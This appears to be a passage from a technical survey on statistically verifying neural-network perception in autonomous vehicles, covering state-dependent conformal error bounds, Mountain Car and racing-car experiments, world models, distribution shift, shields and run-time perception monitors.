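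These weights depend on time, so they work best if every run reaches the difficult places at the same time. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) argue in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* that perception error usually depends more on the state than on time, for example because images blur at high speed. They therefore let the bound vary with the vehicle's position.

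### State-dependent bounds

Their method divides the state space into M regions. A run's score for a region is its largest perception error while the state is in that region, and the method ranks these scores to set the region's bound. Giving each region a failure probability of α/M limits the probability of a violation anywhere in the run to α, by the union bound. This correction depends on the number of regions instead of the number of steps. At 95 percent, seven regions need 139 runs in each region's ranking, while 90 steps would need 1,799.

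The reachable-set computation then runs as usual, allowing the error to take any value up to the bound for the region that the state is in. Waite and colleagues prove that a new run stays inside the computed sets at every step with probability at least 1 − α. If a run leaves the sets at step k, at least one error up to step k must have exceeded its bound, because the sets contain every state that errors within the bounds can produce. The probability that a run has such an error is at most α. This α covers the whole run, so there is no need to multiply probabilities across steps.

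Dean and colleagues had to resolve a circular dependence, since the errors stay small only if the vehicle stays near its training data, which in turn requires small errors. Here, the runs are recorded in closed loop with the same controller, so they already contain the states to which the errors lead. However, the data no longer apply if the controller changes. Waite and colleagues leave to future work the use of runs recorded with a different controller and the move from simulated to real systems.

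The proposition and the theorem state the guarantee as a probability over the new run's start and errors, as if the bound were fixed. The ranking argument proves the guarantee only on average over calibration sets as well as new runs. The difference is small in the paper's experiments, which use 1,500 runs to set the bounds, because the true coverage for a given calibration set would typically be within about one percentage point of the average.

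### Searching for regions

The boundaries matter because a region that mixes easy and difficult places gets the bound of the difficult ones. Waite and colleagues look for boundaries that minimize a loss, and Geng and colleagues, who extended the method in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification*, use the same idea with

loss = Σ 0.9ᵗ · wᵢ · ηᵢ,

where the sum runs over all recorded states. t is the time step of the record, ηᵢ is the bound of its region, and wᵢ is the number of records in that region. The factor 0.9ᵗ gives a record at step 22 about a tenth of the weight of one at the start, because early errors spread through the rest of the computation.

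Moving a boundary changes the loss in jumps, so gradient methods do not work. The researchers instead use a genetic algorithm, which starts with 1,000 random sets of boundaries and keeps the half with the lowest loss. It fills the other half with new sets that take each boundary from one of two parents, and replaces some boundaries at random. After 100 generations, it returns the set with the lowest loss. In the extended version, the search also distributes the failure probability α unevenly among the regions. It can give a very small share to a region whose scores barely vary, since that region's bound hardly grows, and leave more for regions with occasional large errors.

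The search uses 500 runs and the bounds come from another 1,500. If the same runs were used for both, the regions would fit the errors in those particular runs, and a new run would no longer be exchangeable with them.

A reachable set can spread into places that no recorded run visited, where there are no errors to rank. The extended method joins such an empty box to the neighbouring region with the lowest bound. The theorem still applies because it concerns runs that actually occur, and the enlarged region has the same scores as its visited part. However, the bound is not evidence of how well the network would perform in the empty box.

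### Mountain Car

The main test case is Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a weak car must climb a hill. With position p, velocity v and thrust u between −1 and 1, the rules are

p ← p + v

v ← v + 0.0015·u − 0.0025·cos(3p).

Gravity can be stronger than the engine, so the car must first roll up the opposite slope to gain speed. A convolutional network estimates the car's position p from a grey image of 400 × 600 pixels. The controller, a small neural network, also receives the true velocity. Waite and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs of up to 90 steps, with starting positions drawn uniformly between −0.55 and −0.45. They kept 2,000 runs for testing.

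With one error bound for the whole state space, the widest reachable interval was 0.939, more than half of the 1.8-unit position range. Seven regions of equal width reduced this to 0.203, and seven regions chosen by the genetic search reduced it to 0.115. More regions did not always help, since four equal regions gave 0.230 but five gave 0.520.

Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with several versions of each method. The table gives the total interval width over all steps, the widest interval, the computing time and the share of test runs that stayed within the error bounds throughout. The regional bounds in the table use equal failure shares.

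| Method | Sum of widths | Widest interval | Hours | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 0.456 | 116.4 | 95.1% |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 0.168 | 107.3 | 95.4% |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256.0 | 95.2% |
| Time-based, 100 runs for weights | 6.611 | 0.225 | 49.1 | 95.3% |
| Time-based, 200 runs for weights | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48.4 | 94.2% |

Seven regions give a total of 4.360, which is 21 percent smaller than the best time-based result of 5.508, but they take 256 hours instead of 48. They take longer because a reachable set that straddles a region boundary falls under two bounds, and the tool has to follow each part separately. With seven regions, uneven shares made almost no difference, giving a total of 4.362.

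The time-based results also vary with the number of runs used to choose weights, without a steady trend. Waite and colleagues compared their widest interval, 0.115, with the time-based figure for 100 runs, 0.225, which is a 49 percent reduction. The reduction is 35 percent when compared with the figure for 200 runs, 0.177.

Geng and colleagues point out that their smallest sets have higher test coverage than the best baseline, 95.2 against 94.2 percent. The difference is weak evidence, because chance alone moves coverage by about 0.7 points with 2,000 test runs and bounds from one calibration set. Coverage near 95 percent shows that the union bound was only slightly conservative here. If the same runs had violated the bounds in all seven regions, coverage would have been above 99 percent.

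Waite and colleagues calibrated on starts between −0.55 and −0.45, and they plot the reachable sets of their best method and the baseline for this whole range, but the widths and computing times they list come only from starts between −0.51 and −0.49. Geng and colleagues list 200 pieces of width 0.0001, which also add up to 0.02, a fifth of the calibrated range. The 5 percent failure probability is an average over all starts. In the worst case, every failing run begins in that fifth, and a run from there fails with probability 25 percent. Calibrating on runs from the same fifth would make the 5 percent apply there.

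### What the blurred images test

In the Mountain Car study, the network's training images varied in contrast but had no blur. The researchers then blurred every image in all 4,000 runs by overlaying two half-strength copies rendered from positions 0.005 to the left and right. Both papers present this as a test under unfamiliar conditions, and Geng and colleagues call it distribution shift.

The shift is between the network's training images and the calibration images, which conformal prediction does not require to match. The calibration and test runs had the same blur, so they were exchangeable, and the theory predicts coverage near 95 percent. The study shows that engineers can obtain a valid bound for a network working outside its training conditions if they record new runs in those conditions. It does not test whether a bound calibrated on sharp images holds for blurred ones.

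### The racing car and merged branches

The second case is a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that senses corridor walls with 21 laser distance readings instead of a camera. A neural network estimates the car's heading and distance relative to a reference path, and a particle filter, which tracks many guesses of the car's position, smooths the estimates. Such a filter's output depends on earlier readings, which complicated the frame-by-frame test of Li and colleagues' drone contract. A score for a whole run already includes the effect of those earlier readings.

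Geng and colleagues recorded 4,000 runs of 50 steps around a corner, with ten decisions a second. They divided the floor into regions along both axes and used 1,000 runs for the search and 1,000 for the bounds. With nine regions and uneven shares, the reachable sets covered 2.456 m² in total, half a percent less than the 2.469 m² for the best time-based bound. The time-based results alone varied by more than that, from 2.469 to 2.626 m², depending on the number of runs used for the weights. The nine regions kept the car at least 20.95 cm from the walls, compared with 19.29 to 19.99 cm for the time-based bounds. Computing times were similar.

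The controller probably explains part of the small difference. It steers 15 degrees left or right, depending only on the sign of the sum of the estimated heading and distance errors. A perception error therefore changes the action only when the true sum is close to zero, but then the analysis has to consider steering in both directions. Tighter bounds make these cases rarer but don't eliminate them.

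Test coverage with regional bounds was between 96.6 and 97.7 percent, above the target of 95. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the union bound over regions. Their ranking may also contribute, because each region ranks only the runs that entered it. If half the runs enter a region that is allotted a 1 percent failure probability, that region adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the failure probability of a random run. Giving a score of zero to runs that never enter a region would lower its bound and still be valid, since those runs cannot violate it.

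Following left and right steering separately doubles the number of branches each time. Waite and colleagues had already removed any branch that another contained, which cut the time for one piece of the Mountain Car problem from 11,605 to 5,249 seconds without enlarging the result. Geng and colleagues also merge branches when neither contains the other. When the number of branches exceeds a limit, the program groups those with nearby midpoints and encloses each group in one larger set. It represents each branch as a polynomial plus an error interval, averages the group's polynomials, and widens the interval until the set contains every state in the original branches, so the result remains sound.

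| Branches allowed | Total area | Distance from wall | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.885 m² | 8.99 cm | 49.3 |
| 50 | 3.063 m² | 19.92 cm | 73.7 |
| 100 | 2.614 m² | 20.95 cm | 109.4 |
| 300 | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 212.5 |
| 500 | 2.446 m² | 20.95 cm | 335.8 |

Raising the branch limit above 100 doesn't change the car's smallest distance from the wall, because the car comes closest just after the corner, before the number of branches reaches the limit. An engineer who only needs to prove that the car misses the wall can therefore use a limit of 100 and save half the time.

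### The gap between an image controller and a simpler one

Some controllers turn an image directly into an action, without producing a state estimate that could be compared with the true state. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) handles these by training a small network that reads the true state and imitates the image controller. Existing tools can verify the loop with the small network. The paper then uses conformal prediction to bound the gap between this loop and the original one, and enlarges the reachable sets to cover it.

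They tried two kinds of gap. For the trajectory gap, they start both loops from the same state and take the largest distance between them over the whole run, adding up the differences in all state variables. If β is the ranked bound on this score, the enlarged set at each step is

{ x : |x − x′| ≤ β for some x′ in Rₖ },

where Rₖ is the reachable set of the loop with the small network. For the action gap, they take the largest difference between the two controllers' actions during a run. If γ is the bound on it, and the small network's actions over the current set lie between u_min and u_max, the next set contains every state that an action between u_min − γ and u_max + γ can cause.

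The trajectory margin is the same at every step because its score already covers the whole run. The action margin enters the dynamics at every step, and the analysis allows for its worst value each time, so its effects can accumulate.

The experiments used an inverted pendulum, Mountain Car and a cart that balances a pole, all with controllers that take images as input. The researchers divided the starting states into regions (64 for the pendulum) and sampled 60 runs in each. They trained either one small network for all starting states or several for different parts (four for the pendulum and the cart, ten for Mountain Car). A cell of starting states counted as truly safe if ten simulated runs from it all ended in the goal. The table shows the percentage of truly safe cells that each method proved safe.

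| Method | Pendulum | Mountain Car | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction alone | 65.6 | 46.9 | 67.0 |
| Trajectory gap, one network | 46.6 | 72.2 | 72.3 |
| Trajectory gap, several networks | 79.4 | 72.1 | 74.5 |
| Action gap, one network | 6.0 | 10.5 | 65.5 |
| Action gap, several networks | 40.5 | 26.6 | 72.4 |

Bounding trajectories worked better than bounding actions in every case, by a factor of about two or more for the pendulum and Mountain Car. Using several networks helped most where a single network imitated the controller poorly. At least 96 percent of the cells that any method declared safe were truly safe, above the required 95 percent. The worst-case analysis also adds slack, so some runs whose gap exceeds the bound still end in the goal.

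With 60 runs and α = 0.05, the bound is the third largest score. Such a bound has a 42 percent chance of covering fewer than 95 percent of runs from its region, and a 5 percent chance of covering fewer than 90 percent. The largest of the 60 scores would have given at least 95 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence, but with a wider margin. The training procedure adds a further bias if it uses the same kind of check to decide when to stop, because it retrains a network while its gap is above a threshold, which favours samples that make the gap small by chance. Fresh runs after the last round would correct this.

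*Bridging Dimensions* also states its theorem too strongly. According to the theorem, the enlarged sets contain the image controller's entire reachable set with probability 1 − α, but the ranked bound supports only a weaker claim about the run from one randomly drawn start. Suppose that 1 percent of the starts in a region lead to a very large gap. The bound is the third largest of 60 scores, so it accounts for those gaps only if at least three of the 60 sampled starts belong to that 1 percent, which happens about 2 percent of the time. In the other 98 percent of cases, the bound is too small for those starts, and the enlarged sets may omit the places they lead to.

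The method assumes that the state alone determines the image. To test this, the researchers added random noise to the state before the simulator rendered each image. With a standard deviation of 0.1 in the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, the share of safe cells proven safe using the trajectory gap fell from 79.4 to 52.7 percent, but no unsafe cell was proven safe. This noise is independent from frame to frame, unlike a change in lighting that lasts for a whole run.

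### Deterministic world models

An alternative is to keep the image controller and replace only the camera with an image generator. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, use a generator without latent variables, so each state produces exactly one image. They argue that a GAN's latent variables force the verifier to consider many images that the camera would never produce.

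Earlier generators learned to match pixels or to pass a discriminator, while this one also learns to match the controller's response. For each training image, a program covers small patches one after another and records how much the controller's action changes. Pixels in patches that change the action more get a higher weight in the reconstruction error. A second term in the training loss is the squared difference between the controller's actions on the real and the generated image.

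The researchers tested the generator on the three control problems above and on a car that brakes behind a stopped vehicle in CARLA. The car has starting distances of 6 to 8 m and speeds of 6.0 to 6.4 m/s, which makes this a smaller problem than the usual braking benchmark. They ran the loop with real and with generated images from 20 starting states and measured the average deviation as a percentage of the state's range. For ten sets of starting states, they also computed the width of the interval that must contain the safety margin, since a narrower interval makes a proof easier.

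| Problem | Deviation, GAN | Deviation, no action term | Deviation, full model | Interval width, GAN | Interval width, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 5.49% | 0.46% | 0.80% | 0.963 | 0.014 |
| Mountain Car | 3.52% | 3.05% | 0.07% | 0.322 | 0.173 |
| Pendulum | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.08% | 1.533 | 0.793 |
| Braking car | 5.26% | 5.28% | 4.45% | 1.832 | 0.477 |

In Mountain Car, pixel error was a poor guide to the controller's behavior. Adding the action term slightly raised the generated images' mean squared pixel error, from 0.0023 to 0.0029, but cut the average action error from 0.248 to 0.018. When the researchers gave the action term 1,000 times its usual weight, the images became much worse, but the trajectories still matched well. They say the model then fits the controller rather than the camera, so it would have to be retrained if the controller changed.

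The benefit is smaller for the braking car. The generator without latents narrows the interval by almost three quarters, but its trajectories deviate from the real ones nearly as much as the GAN's do. The "real" loop is approximate in this case, because at each step the researchers used the recorded frame whose distance was the closest match.

With the latents removed, the researchers still had to choose how to divide the starting states into cells. In all four problems, the image generator and the controller caused most of the looseness in the computed sets, and their share grew with cell size. They therefore split each loose cell along the state variable that changes the controller's actions most during a simulated run. For the cart and pole, this left 8.2 percent of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 21.9 percent when they split every variable. For the braking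 car, where the starting set also includes the unknown strength of the brakes, 55.6 percent remained undecided.

These proofs hold for the loop with the generator, and the researchers state that they have not transferred the proofs to the real system. They suggest bounding the deviation between the two loops statistically, which could be done with the trajectory gap from *Bridging Dimensions*. A single 95 percent bound needs at least 19 starting states, and the researchers used 20 per problem. However, they report average deviations, and the bound requires the largest deviation in each run.

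Akinwande and colleagues object that a deterministic model is easier to verify because it contains no environmental variation to bound. A calibrated error bound would bring this variation back, but only as a single number. Suppose a low sun spoils perception in 10 percent of runs. A 95 percent bound then has to cover half of the spoiled runs, and its wide margin applies to all the others. If the sun spoils only 3 percent of runs, the bound can leave them all out, and the proof still holds with probability 95 percent even if every one of them ends in a crash.

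## What happens when the images change

If a low sun spoils perception in 3 percent of the recorded runs, an error bound that holds for 95 percent of the runs can still fail in all of these and in another 2 percent that are ordinary runs. In a winter when the sun spoils 30 percent of runs, the same bound would hold for only about 69 percent of runs, even though the network, the controller and the vehicle have not changed.

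### Four sources of shift

The images can change with the weather, light, site or camera, when the vehicle moves from simulation to the real world, or when a new controller takes it through different states. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, distinguish control-based shift, caused by a new controller, from deployment shift, which covers the other changes. Under control-based shift, the vehicle visits states with different frequencies, but the probability of each reading in a given state stays the same. Deployment shift changes those probabilities.

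In the table, "lost" means that the old data no longer support the claim, not that the vehicle has become unsafe.

| Change | Image generator | Perception contract | Counted errors | Bound from whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather or light | Kept only within the range of light in the training images | Proof kept, tests lost outside the sampled conditions | Lost | Lost |
| New site or camera | Lost | Proof kept, tests lost | Lost | Lost |
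| Simulator to reality | Lost | Proof kept, tests lost | Lost | Lost |
| New controller | Generator kept, proof to be rerun | Tests kept in the sampled states, proof to be redone | Error rates kept in narrow cells, failure probability to be recomputed | Lost |

When verification uses contracts, new weather or a new camera invalidates the conformance tests. The correctness proof still holds because it does not refer to images, unless the weather also changes how the vehicle moves. If the controller changes instead, engineers have to repeat the proof with the new control law, but the tests remain valid in the states they covered.

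Error rates measured for each state remain valid under a new controller, because the controller does not affect the probability of a reading in a given state. The controller does affect the largest error in a run. Suppose the network makes a large error in 0.1 percent of the frames from some region, independently from frame to frame. A controller that crosses the region in 10 steps encounters such an error in 1.0 percent of runs, and one that stays there for 30 steps encounters one in 3.0 percent. The regional bounds of Waite and colleagues vary with the state, but they are computed by ranking the largest error from each run in a region, so they also depend on how long the old controller kept the car there.

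Per-state error rates remain valid for a new controller only under two conditions. The cells must be narrow, since the new controller may hold the aircraft near one edge of a position class 3.2 m wide, where the error rate differs from the class average. The state must also include everything about the motion that affects the images. For example, a controller that moves the aircraft faster produces more motion blur, which changes the error rates if the state doesn't include speed. If the new controller reaches cells with no recorded data, the Clopper–Pearson interval for their error rates runs from 0 to 1.

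### How much a small shift can cost

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

If the distribution of whole runs shifts by a distance of 0.03, a bound that held with 95 percent probability still holds with at least 92 percent probability.

Small shifts per frame add up over a run. Suppose that in every state, whatever happened earlier in the run, the distribution of the network's estimate moves by at most δ. Replacing the old distribution with the new one in a single frame changes the probability of any event in the run by at most δ, so replacing it in all T frames changes that probability by at most T·δ. With δ = 0.001 and 90 frames, the change can reach 0.09, and a 95 percent guarantee falls to 86 percent. To lose no more than one percentage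 point over 90 frames, δ would have to stay below about 0.00011.

A slightly tighter limit is 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ, which is 8.6 percent here. If a dangerous misreading never happened before and now happens independently in one frame in a thousand, the probability of at least one misreading rises by exactly this amount. Most shifts have a smaller effect. If a detector's miss rate rises from 1.0 to 1.1 percent, the distance per frame is also 0.001, but the probability of at least one miss in 90 frames rises only from 59.5 to 63.0 percent.

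Testers will struggle to notice such a shift. They would need about 160,000 independent frames from each condition to tell a miss rate of 1.1 percent from one of 1.0 percent with 80 percent reliability, at the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate.

The bound's usefulness depends on whether one measures the distance between distributions of images, estimates or errors. Photographs of two different runways never match pixel for pixel, so the distance between the image distributions is 1 and the bound gives no information. The estimates are a function of the images, so the distance between their distributions cannot be larger. The distance between the distributions of a run's largest error can be smaller still.

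Total variation also ignores the size of an error. Suppose a mechanic remounts the taxiing camera with a slight twist, so the network reads every heading 1 degree too high but the position correctly. Every estimate changes, so the total variation distance may be large. Under the benchmark's control law, the aircraft settles 0.59 m from the centreline, where 0.74 times its offset balances 0.44 times the 1-degree bias. A contract that permits heading errors of more than a degree covers this case.

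### Conformal bounds that allow for a shift

If the distribution of run scores shifts by a total variation distance of at most ε, one can keep 95 percent coverage by asking the old data for a stricter bound. The rank becomes

r = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α + ε)⌉,

because the shift can take away at most ε of the coverage. Cauchois, Gupta, Ali and Duchi develop the same idea for other measures of distance in *Robust Validation* (2024). The table applies it to 1,500 calibration runs. The last column shows the width for errors that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

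| Allowed shift ε | Level asked of the old data | Bound is the | Width if errors are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 75th largest score | 1.96σ |
| 0.01 | 96% | 60th largest | 2.05σ |
| 0.03 | 98% | 30th largest | 2.33σ |
| 0.04 | 99% | 15th largest | 2.58σ |
| 0.049 | 99.9% | Largest | 3.29σ |
| 0.05 | 100% | No finite bound | – |

A shift of 0.03 therefore widens the bound by 19 percent, provided the errors are normally distributed. If the errors come from a few bad conditions, the bound can jump instead. In the low-sun example, a 98 percent bound has to cover a third of the runs spoiled by glare, so it rises from the size of an ordinary error to the size of a glare error.

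This method needs a value for ε, which engineers cannot estimate from the old data. They could estimate it from new runs, but distinguishing a 5 percent rate of exceeded bounds from an 8 percent rate takes about 380 of them. With only 19 new runs, they could compute a new but loose 95 percent bound for the new conditions. The tolerance is therefore most useful when nobody can record runs in the new conditions in advance, in which case engineers have to assume a value for ε.

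Reweighting requires more knowledge and can handle much larger shifts. In the version for covariate shift that Tibshirani, Foygel Barber, Candès and Ramdas published in 2019, the conditions occur in new proportions, but the errors under each condition keep their old distribution. Each calibration run gets a weight w, the ratio of its condition's probability in the new setting to that in the old one. The bound is the smallest score q for which

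(sum of the weights of runs with scores up to q) / (sum of all weights + weight of the new run) ≥ 1 − α.

In the winter example, low-sun runs go from 3 to 30 percent of all runs, so each gets a weight of 10, and every other run gets 0.70/0.97 = 0.72. Of the 1,500 calibration runs, 45 have a low sun. If these have the largest errors, the old bound, the 75th largest score, comes from an ordinary run, while the weighted bound for a new low-sun run is the seventh largest low-sun score. The total variation distance between the two mixtures is 0.27, far more than the tolerance method could handle. Reweighting reduces the effective sample size, because a few runs now have much of the total weight. By the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,500 runs are equivalent to about 430 equally weighted ones.

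The ratio is harder to find for images than for something engineers can measure, such as the height of the sun, because nobody knows the probability of a particular picture in the old or new setting. Engineers can train a classifier to tell old images from new ones and compute the ratio from its output, but then the guarantee depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the two sets of images do not overlap, as with two different airports, the ratio is infinite and the old runs provide no bound.

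In 2021, Gibbs and Candès proposed a third method, which loosens the bound after each miss and tightens it after every other prediction. It controls the long-run average miss rate without any assumption about the shift. However, it needs the true error after each prediction, which a moving vehicle does not have. Misses can also cluster in one run, because the method controls only the long-run average.

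### Testing an old model in a new environment

Peper, Miao, Mitra and Ruchkin ask whether an old model still fits. Their method in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* has three steps:

1. Divide the states into tiles and record the network's estimates in the old environment E. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each estimate in each tile, with an error allowance α, and combine the intervals with the known controller and dynamics into an interval Markov model.
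2. Use a probabilistic model checker to compute 1 − β, the lowest probability, over all rates inside the intervals, that the system meets its requirement.
3. Record runs in the new environment E′ and compute 1 − γ, the probability that the new error rates also lie inside the old intervals.

If the new rates lie inside the intervals, the safety figure from step 2 applies to the new environment without another proof, because the model checker has already covered every rate in them. This holds even if the intervals were wrong for the old environment.

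Step 3 is Bayesian. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Peper and colleagues start from the version in which all lists are equally likely, which amounts to one imaginary observation of each estimate, and then add the counts from the new data. In their Mountain Car example, a tile has 11 possible error classes with counts 0, 3, 7, 11, 7 and then zeros, so the parameters become 1, 4, 8, 12, 8 and then ones. A program draws many lists from this distribution, and the tile's 1 − γ is the share of lists whose entries all fall inside the old intervals. Because there are only 28 real observations, the imaginary ones give the seven classes that never occurred a combined 7/39, or 18 percent, of the expected probability.

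The first test used a synthetic system in which an agent walks from (0, 0) towards a waypoint at (10, 10) in steps of at most 0.7 units. It succeeds if it comes within 2 units of the waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting the barriers at x = 12 and y = 12. The agent knows its own position, but it reads the waypoint's position with noise that shrinks as it approaches. With 576 tiles, 200 readings per tile and α = 0.05, the model guarantees success with probability at least 69 percent from the origin and 84 percent from (7.5, 7.5). The guarantee is loose, since every simulated run in the unchanged environment succeeded.

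Peper and colleagues then added a constant bias to the readings and validated the model on 1,000 runs per environment. In four trials without a bias, the confidence 1 − γ was 78, 76, 71 and 65 percent. It was 0.0000 in all ten environments with biases from 2.45 to 3.00 units, where the success rate ranged from 50.5 down to 2.5 percent. Any reasonable threshold separates the two groups. But even the smallest bias is larger than the 2-unit radius around the waypoint that counts as success. The researchers excluded smaller biases because they could not clearly label those environments as inside or outside the model. The test shows that the method detects shifts that make at least about half of the runs fail, but not whether it detects milder ones.

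Safety and validity trade off. A smaller α widens the intervals, so a new environment fits more easily, but the guaranteed safety drops. Finer tiles mostly have the opposite effect. Reducing the tile width from 1.0 to 0.5 units raised the safety figure from 3.6 to 99.98 percent and lowered the confidence from 46 to 41 percent. With the same α, the 0.5-unit tiles gave only 69 to 84 percent safety at the listed starting positions, so the two experiments probably differ in their starting point or noise.

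For Mountain Car, the researchers divided position and velocity into 1,008 tiles and collected 100 noisy images in each. The car has to reach the goal at position 0.45 within 200 steps. The paper's two example starts, at positions 0.2 and 0.3, both have a guarantee of 99.91 percent. The car starting at 0.2 is already moving at its top speed of 0.07 per step and needs only about four steps. The validation data came from 50 further episodes with the same image noise, so this case study doesn't include a shifted environment. However, in four example images of a car at −0.46, the error grows with noise, from 0.01 without noise to 0.25 at the noise level used for the model, and to 0.46 and 0.58 at stronger levels. The last error is outside the range of −0.5 to 0.5 that the model can represent.

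The theorem about new environments requires all the new error rates to lie inside the old intervals. The researchers suggest the minimum over tiles as a conservative measure of overall confidence, but they use the median because tiles with little data give very low values. With a median of 78 percent, the confidence could still be zero for tiles in the worse half. Even the minimum is too optimistic. If the posteriors of different tiles are independent, the probability that all tiles fit is the product of the individual values, so each of 576 tiles would need 99.991 percent confidence for an overall confidence of 95 percent. The median works well for detecting large shifts, but it is not the confidence that the theorem's condition holds.

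The printed algorithm divides α by the number of possible estimates, so its intervals all hold at once within one tile, but the first theorem requires them to hold in every tile. With α = 0.05 and 1,008 tiles, up to 50 tiles could be expected to contain a wrong interval. Dividing α by the number of tiles as well would raise the upper limit for an estimate seen once in 100 images from 8.0 to 14.7 percent and lower the safety guarantees. The algorithm also computes no interval for an estimate that never occurred in a tile, although the estimate's true rate there could be several percent.

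To find the possible next tiles, the program evaluates the controller and the dynamics only at the corners of each cell of states and estimates. This is enough if both are monotone across the cell, but a neural controller may not be. If it pushes left at both ends of a cell and right in a narrow band between them, the program misses the push to the right, and the model may omit a real transition. In both case studies the model covered all observed transitions, which is reassuring, but this check includes only the runs that the researchers simulated.

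The conclusion of the second theorem refers to the old system, M_E, in both the main text and the appendix. This looks like a slip, because the proof in the appendix is about the system in the new environment, M_E′. The proof holds once the name is corrected. The theorem also states its confidence as a probability over random draws of the validation data, but γ is a Bayesian probability computed from one fixed dataset and a chosen prior.

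### Separate models for separate conditions

Engineers who know in advance which conditions can occur can build a model for each, as Watson and colleagues did for TaxiNet, which classifies the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of the bright images and 53.87 percent of the dark ones. They define a scenario as one condition that lasts for a fixed time, here 20 moves. A matrix A and a vector b summarize each scenario. A contains the probabilities of moving from one safe state to another over the 20 moves, and b the probability of failing from each state. Two scenarios in sequence have the summary

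A = A₁A₂, b = b₁ + A₁b₂,

so engineers can compute a long sequence from short ones with almost no extra work.

From a mostly centred start, the aircraft fails with probability at most 32.3 percent when the light changes from bright to dark, and at most 36.8 percent when it changes from dark to bright. The second bound is higher, probably because an aircraft leaving the dark scenario is often already off centre.

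When the order of the conditions is unknown, Watson and colleagues look for a set Φ of starting distributions with two properties. Every scenario that starts from a distribution in Φ fails with probability at most ε, and the runs that do not fail end in a distribution that is also in Φ. A sequence of k scenarios, in any order, then fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. They try a value of ε, take Φ to be all distributions with the first property, and use a solver to check the second. If the check fails, they raise ε.

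For bright light alone, ε = 0.01 works and gives at most 9.6 percent over ten scenarios, or 200 moves. For any mixture of bright and dark, they use ε = 0.306, which gives 52 percent over two scenarios and 97 percent over ten. The 52 percent figure is below the 55.1 percent they calculate for two dark scenarios from a mostly centred start, so Φ must exclude some of those starts.

Under this rule, engineers do not have to guess the order in which weather conditions will occur, but they still need separate data for each condition. Neither dataset covers dusk, and Watson and colleagues leave gradual shifts to future work. They also give their error rates as point estimates without uncertainty intervals.

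### Shields and the width of the intervals

Scarbro and Mangal use intervals for the error rates while the vehicle is moving, in a program called a shield that blocks risky actions. Offline, engineers list the actions that are acceptable in each true state. A belief assigns a probability to each possible true state. Because the error rates are known only to within intervals, the shield tracks a set of beliefs, which it updates after every action and every reading. It permits an action only if, under every belief in the set, the probability that the action is acceptable is at least β.

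In their example with two states, the current belief in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The next reading has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest updated belief in state 1 is

0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) = 0.538,

and the highest is 0.871. If an action is acceptable only in state 1, a shield with β = 0.6 blocks it, although the belief may be as high as 0.871. With many states, the exact set becomes too complicated to track, so linear programs compute an enclosing set.

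The Clopper–Pearson intervals for all pairs of state and reading hold simultaneously with a chosen confidence λ if the allowed error probability, 1 − λ, is divided among the pairs. Suppose each acceptable action keeps the system safe for one step with probability at least γ (not the same γ as in Peper and colleagues' work). Then, with confidence λ, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. This bound falls quickly as H grows. In the taxiing model, where γ is 1, β = 0.95 guarantees only a 35.8 percent chance of staying safe for 20 steps. Raising that to 95 percent would require β = 0.9974.

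The researchers ran the taxiing model 200 times for each setting. They either drew the error rates from the intervals or chose rates within them to cause failures. A run is stuck if the shield blocks every action. The table gives each shield's lowest failure rate among nine values of β.

| Shield | Failed, drawn rates | Stuck, drawn rates | Failed, worst rates found | Stuck, worst rates found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
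| One belief, from point estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 37.5% | 14.0% |
| Set of beliefs, from intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 27.0% | 34.5% |

The intervals reduce the failure rate by about ten percentage points, a little over two standard errors, but they also block more runs. In a comparison with different perception data, a shield based on conformal prediction failed in 12.5 percent of runs but got stuck in 85.5 percent. Scarbro and Mangal note that this comparison assumes no distribution shift.

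The intervals are presented as protection against deployment shift, but they account only for differences that come from having finite data. A Clopper–Pearson interval narrows as the number of images grows, regardless of whether the weather later changes. On Boeing's 11,108 taxiing images, pooled heading accuracy is 70.0 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 69 to 71. The accuracies in bright and in dark light both lie far outside that interval, and more images from the same mixture would only narrow it further.

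Engineers who want protection against a change of light have to deliberately widen the intervals until they contain the rates for both conditions. A model checker can then assume dark conditions at every step, so the worst-case failure probability for the mostly centred start would be at least the 55.1 percent that Watson and colleagues reported for continuous darkness. Peper and colleagues' validation step also depends on interval width. Very large training sets would make the intervals so narrow that even a harmless change in the images would push the new rates outside them.

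### What a run-time monitor can and cannot do

A run-time monitor checks the perception network during operation and raises an alarm when its output seems unreliable. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys such monitors and sorts them by what they observe. Monitors that observe the input image can use ordinary signal processing to detect camera faults, water drops, and unusual light or weather. They tend to miss changes in content, such as an object of an unknown class, or a pedestrian in winter clothes when the detector was trained on summer images.

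Other input monitors train an autoencoder to compress and rebuild the training images, and they raise an alarm when a rebuilt image differs too much from the original. These are more likely to detect a change in content, but the autoencoder may have learned different features from the perception network, so the two may miss different changes. Internal monitors compare neuron activations with those recorded in training, much as the rules that Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted for the taxiing network do. Output monitors use the network's confidence score, which is often high even when the answer is wrong.

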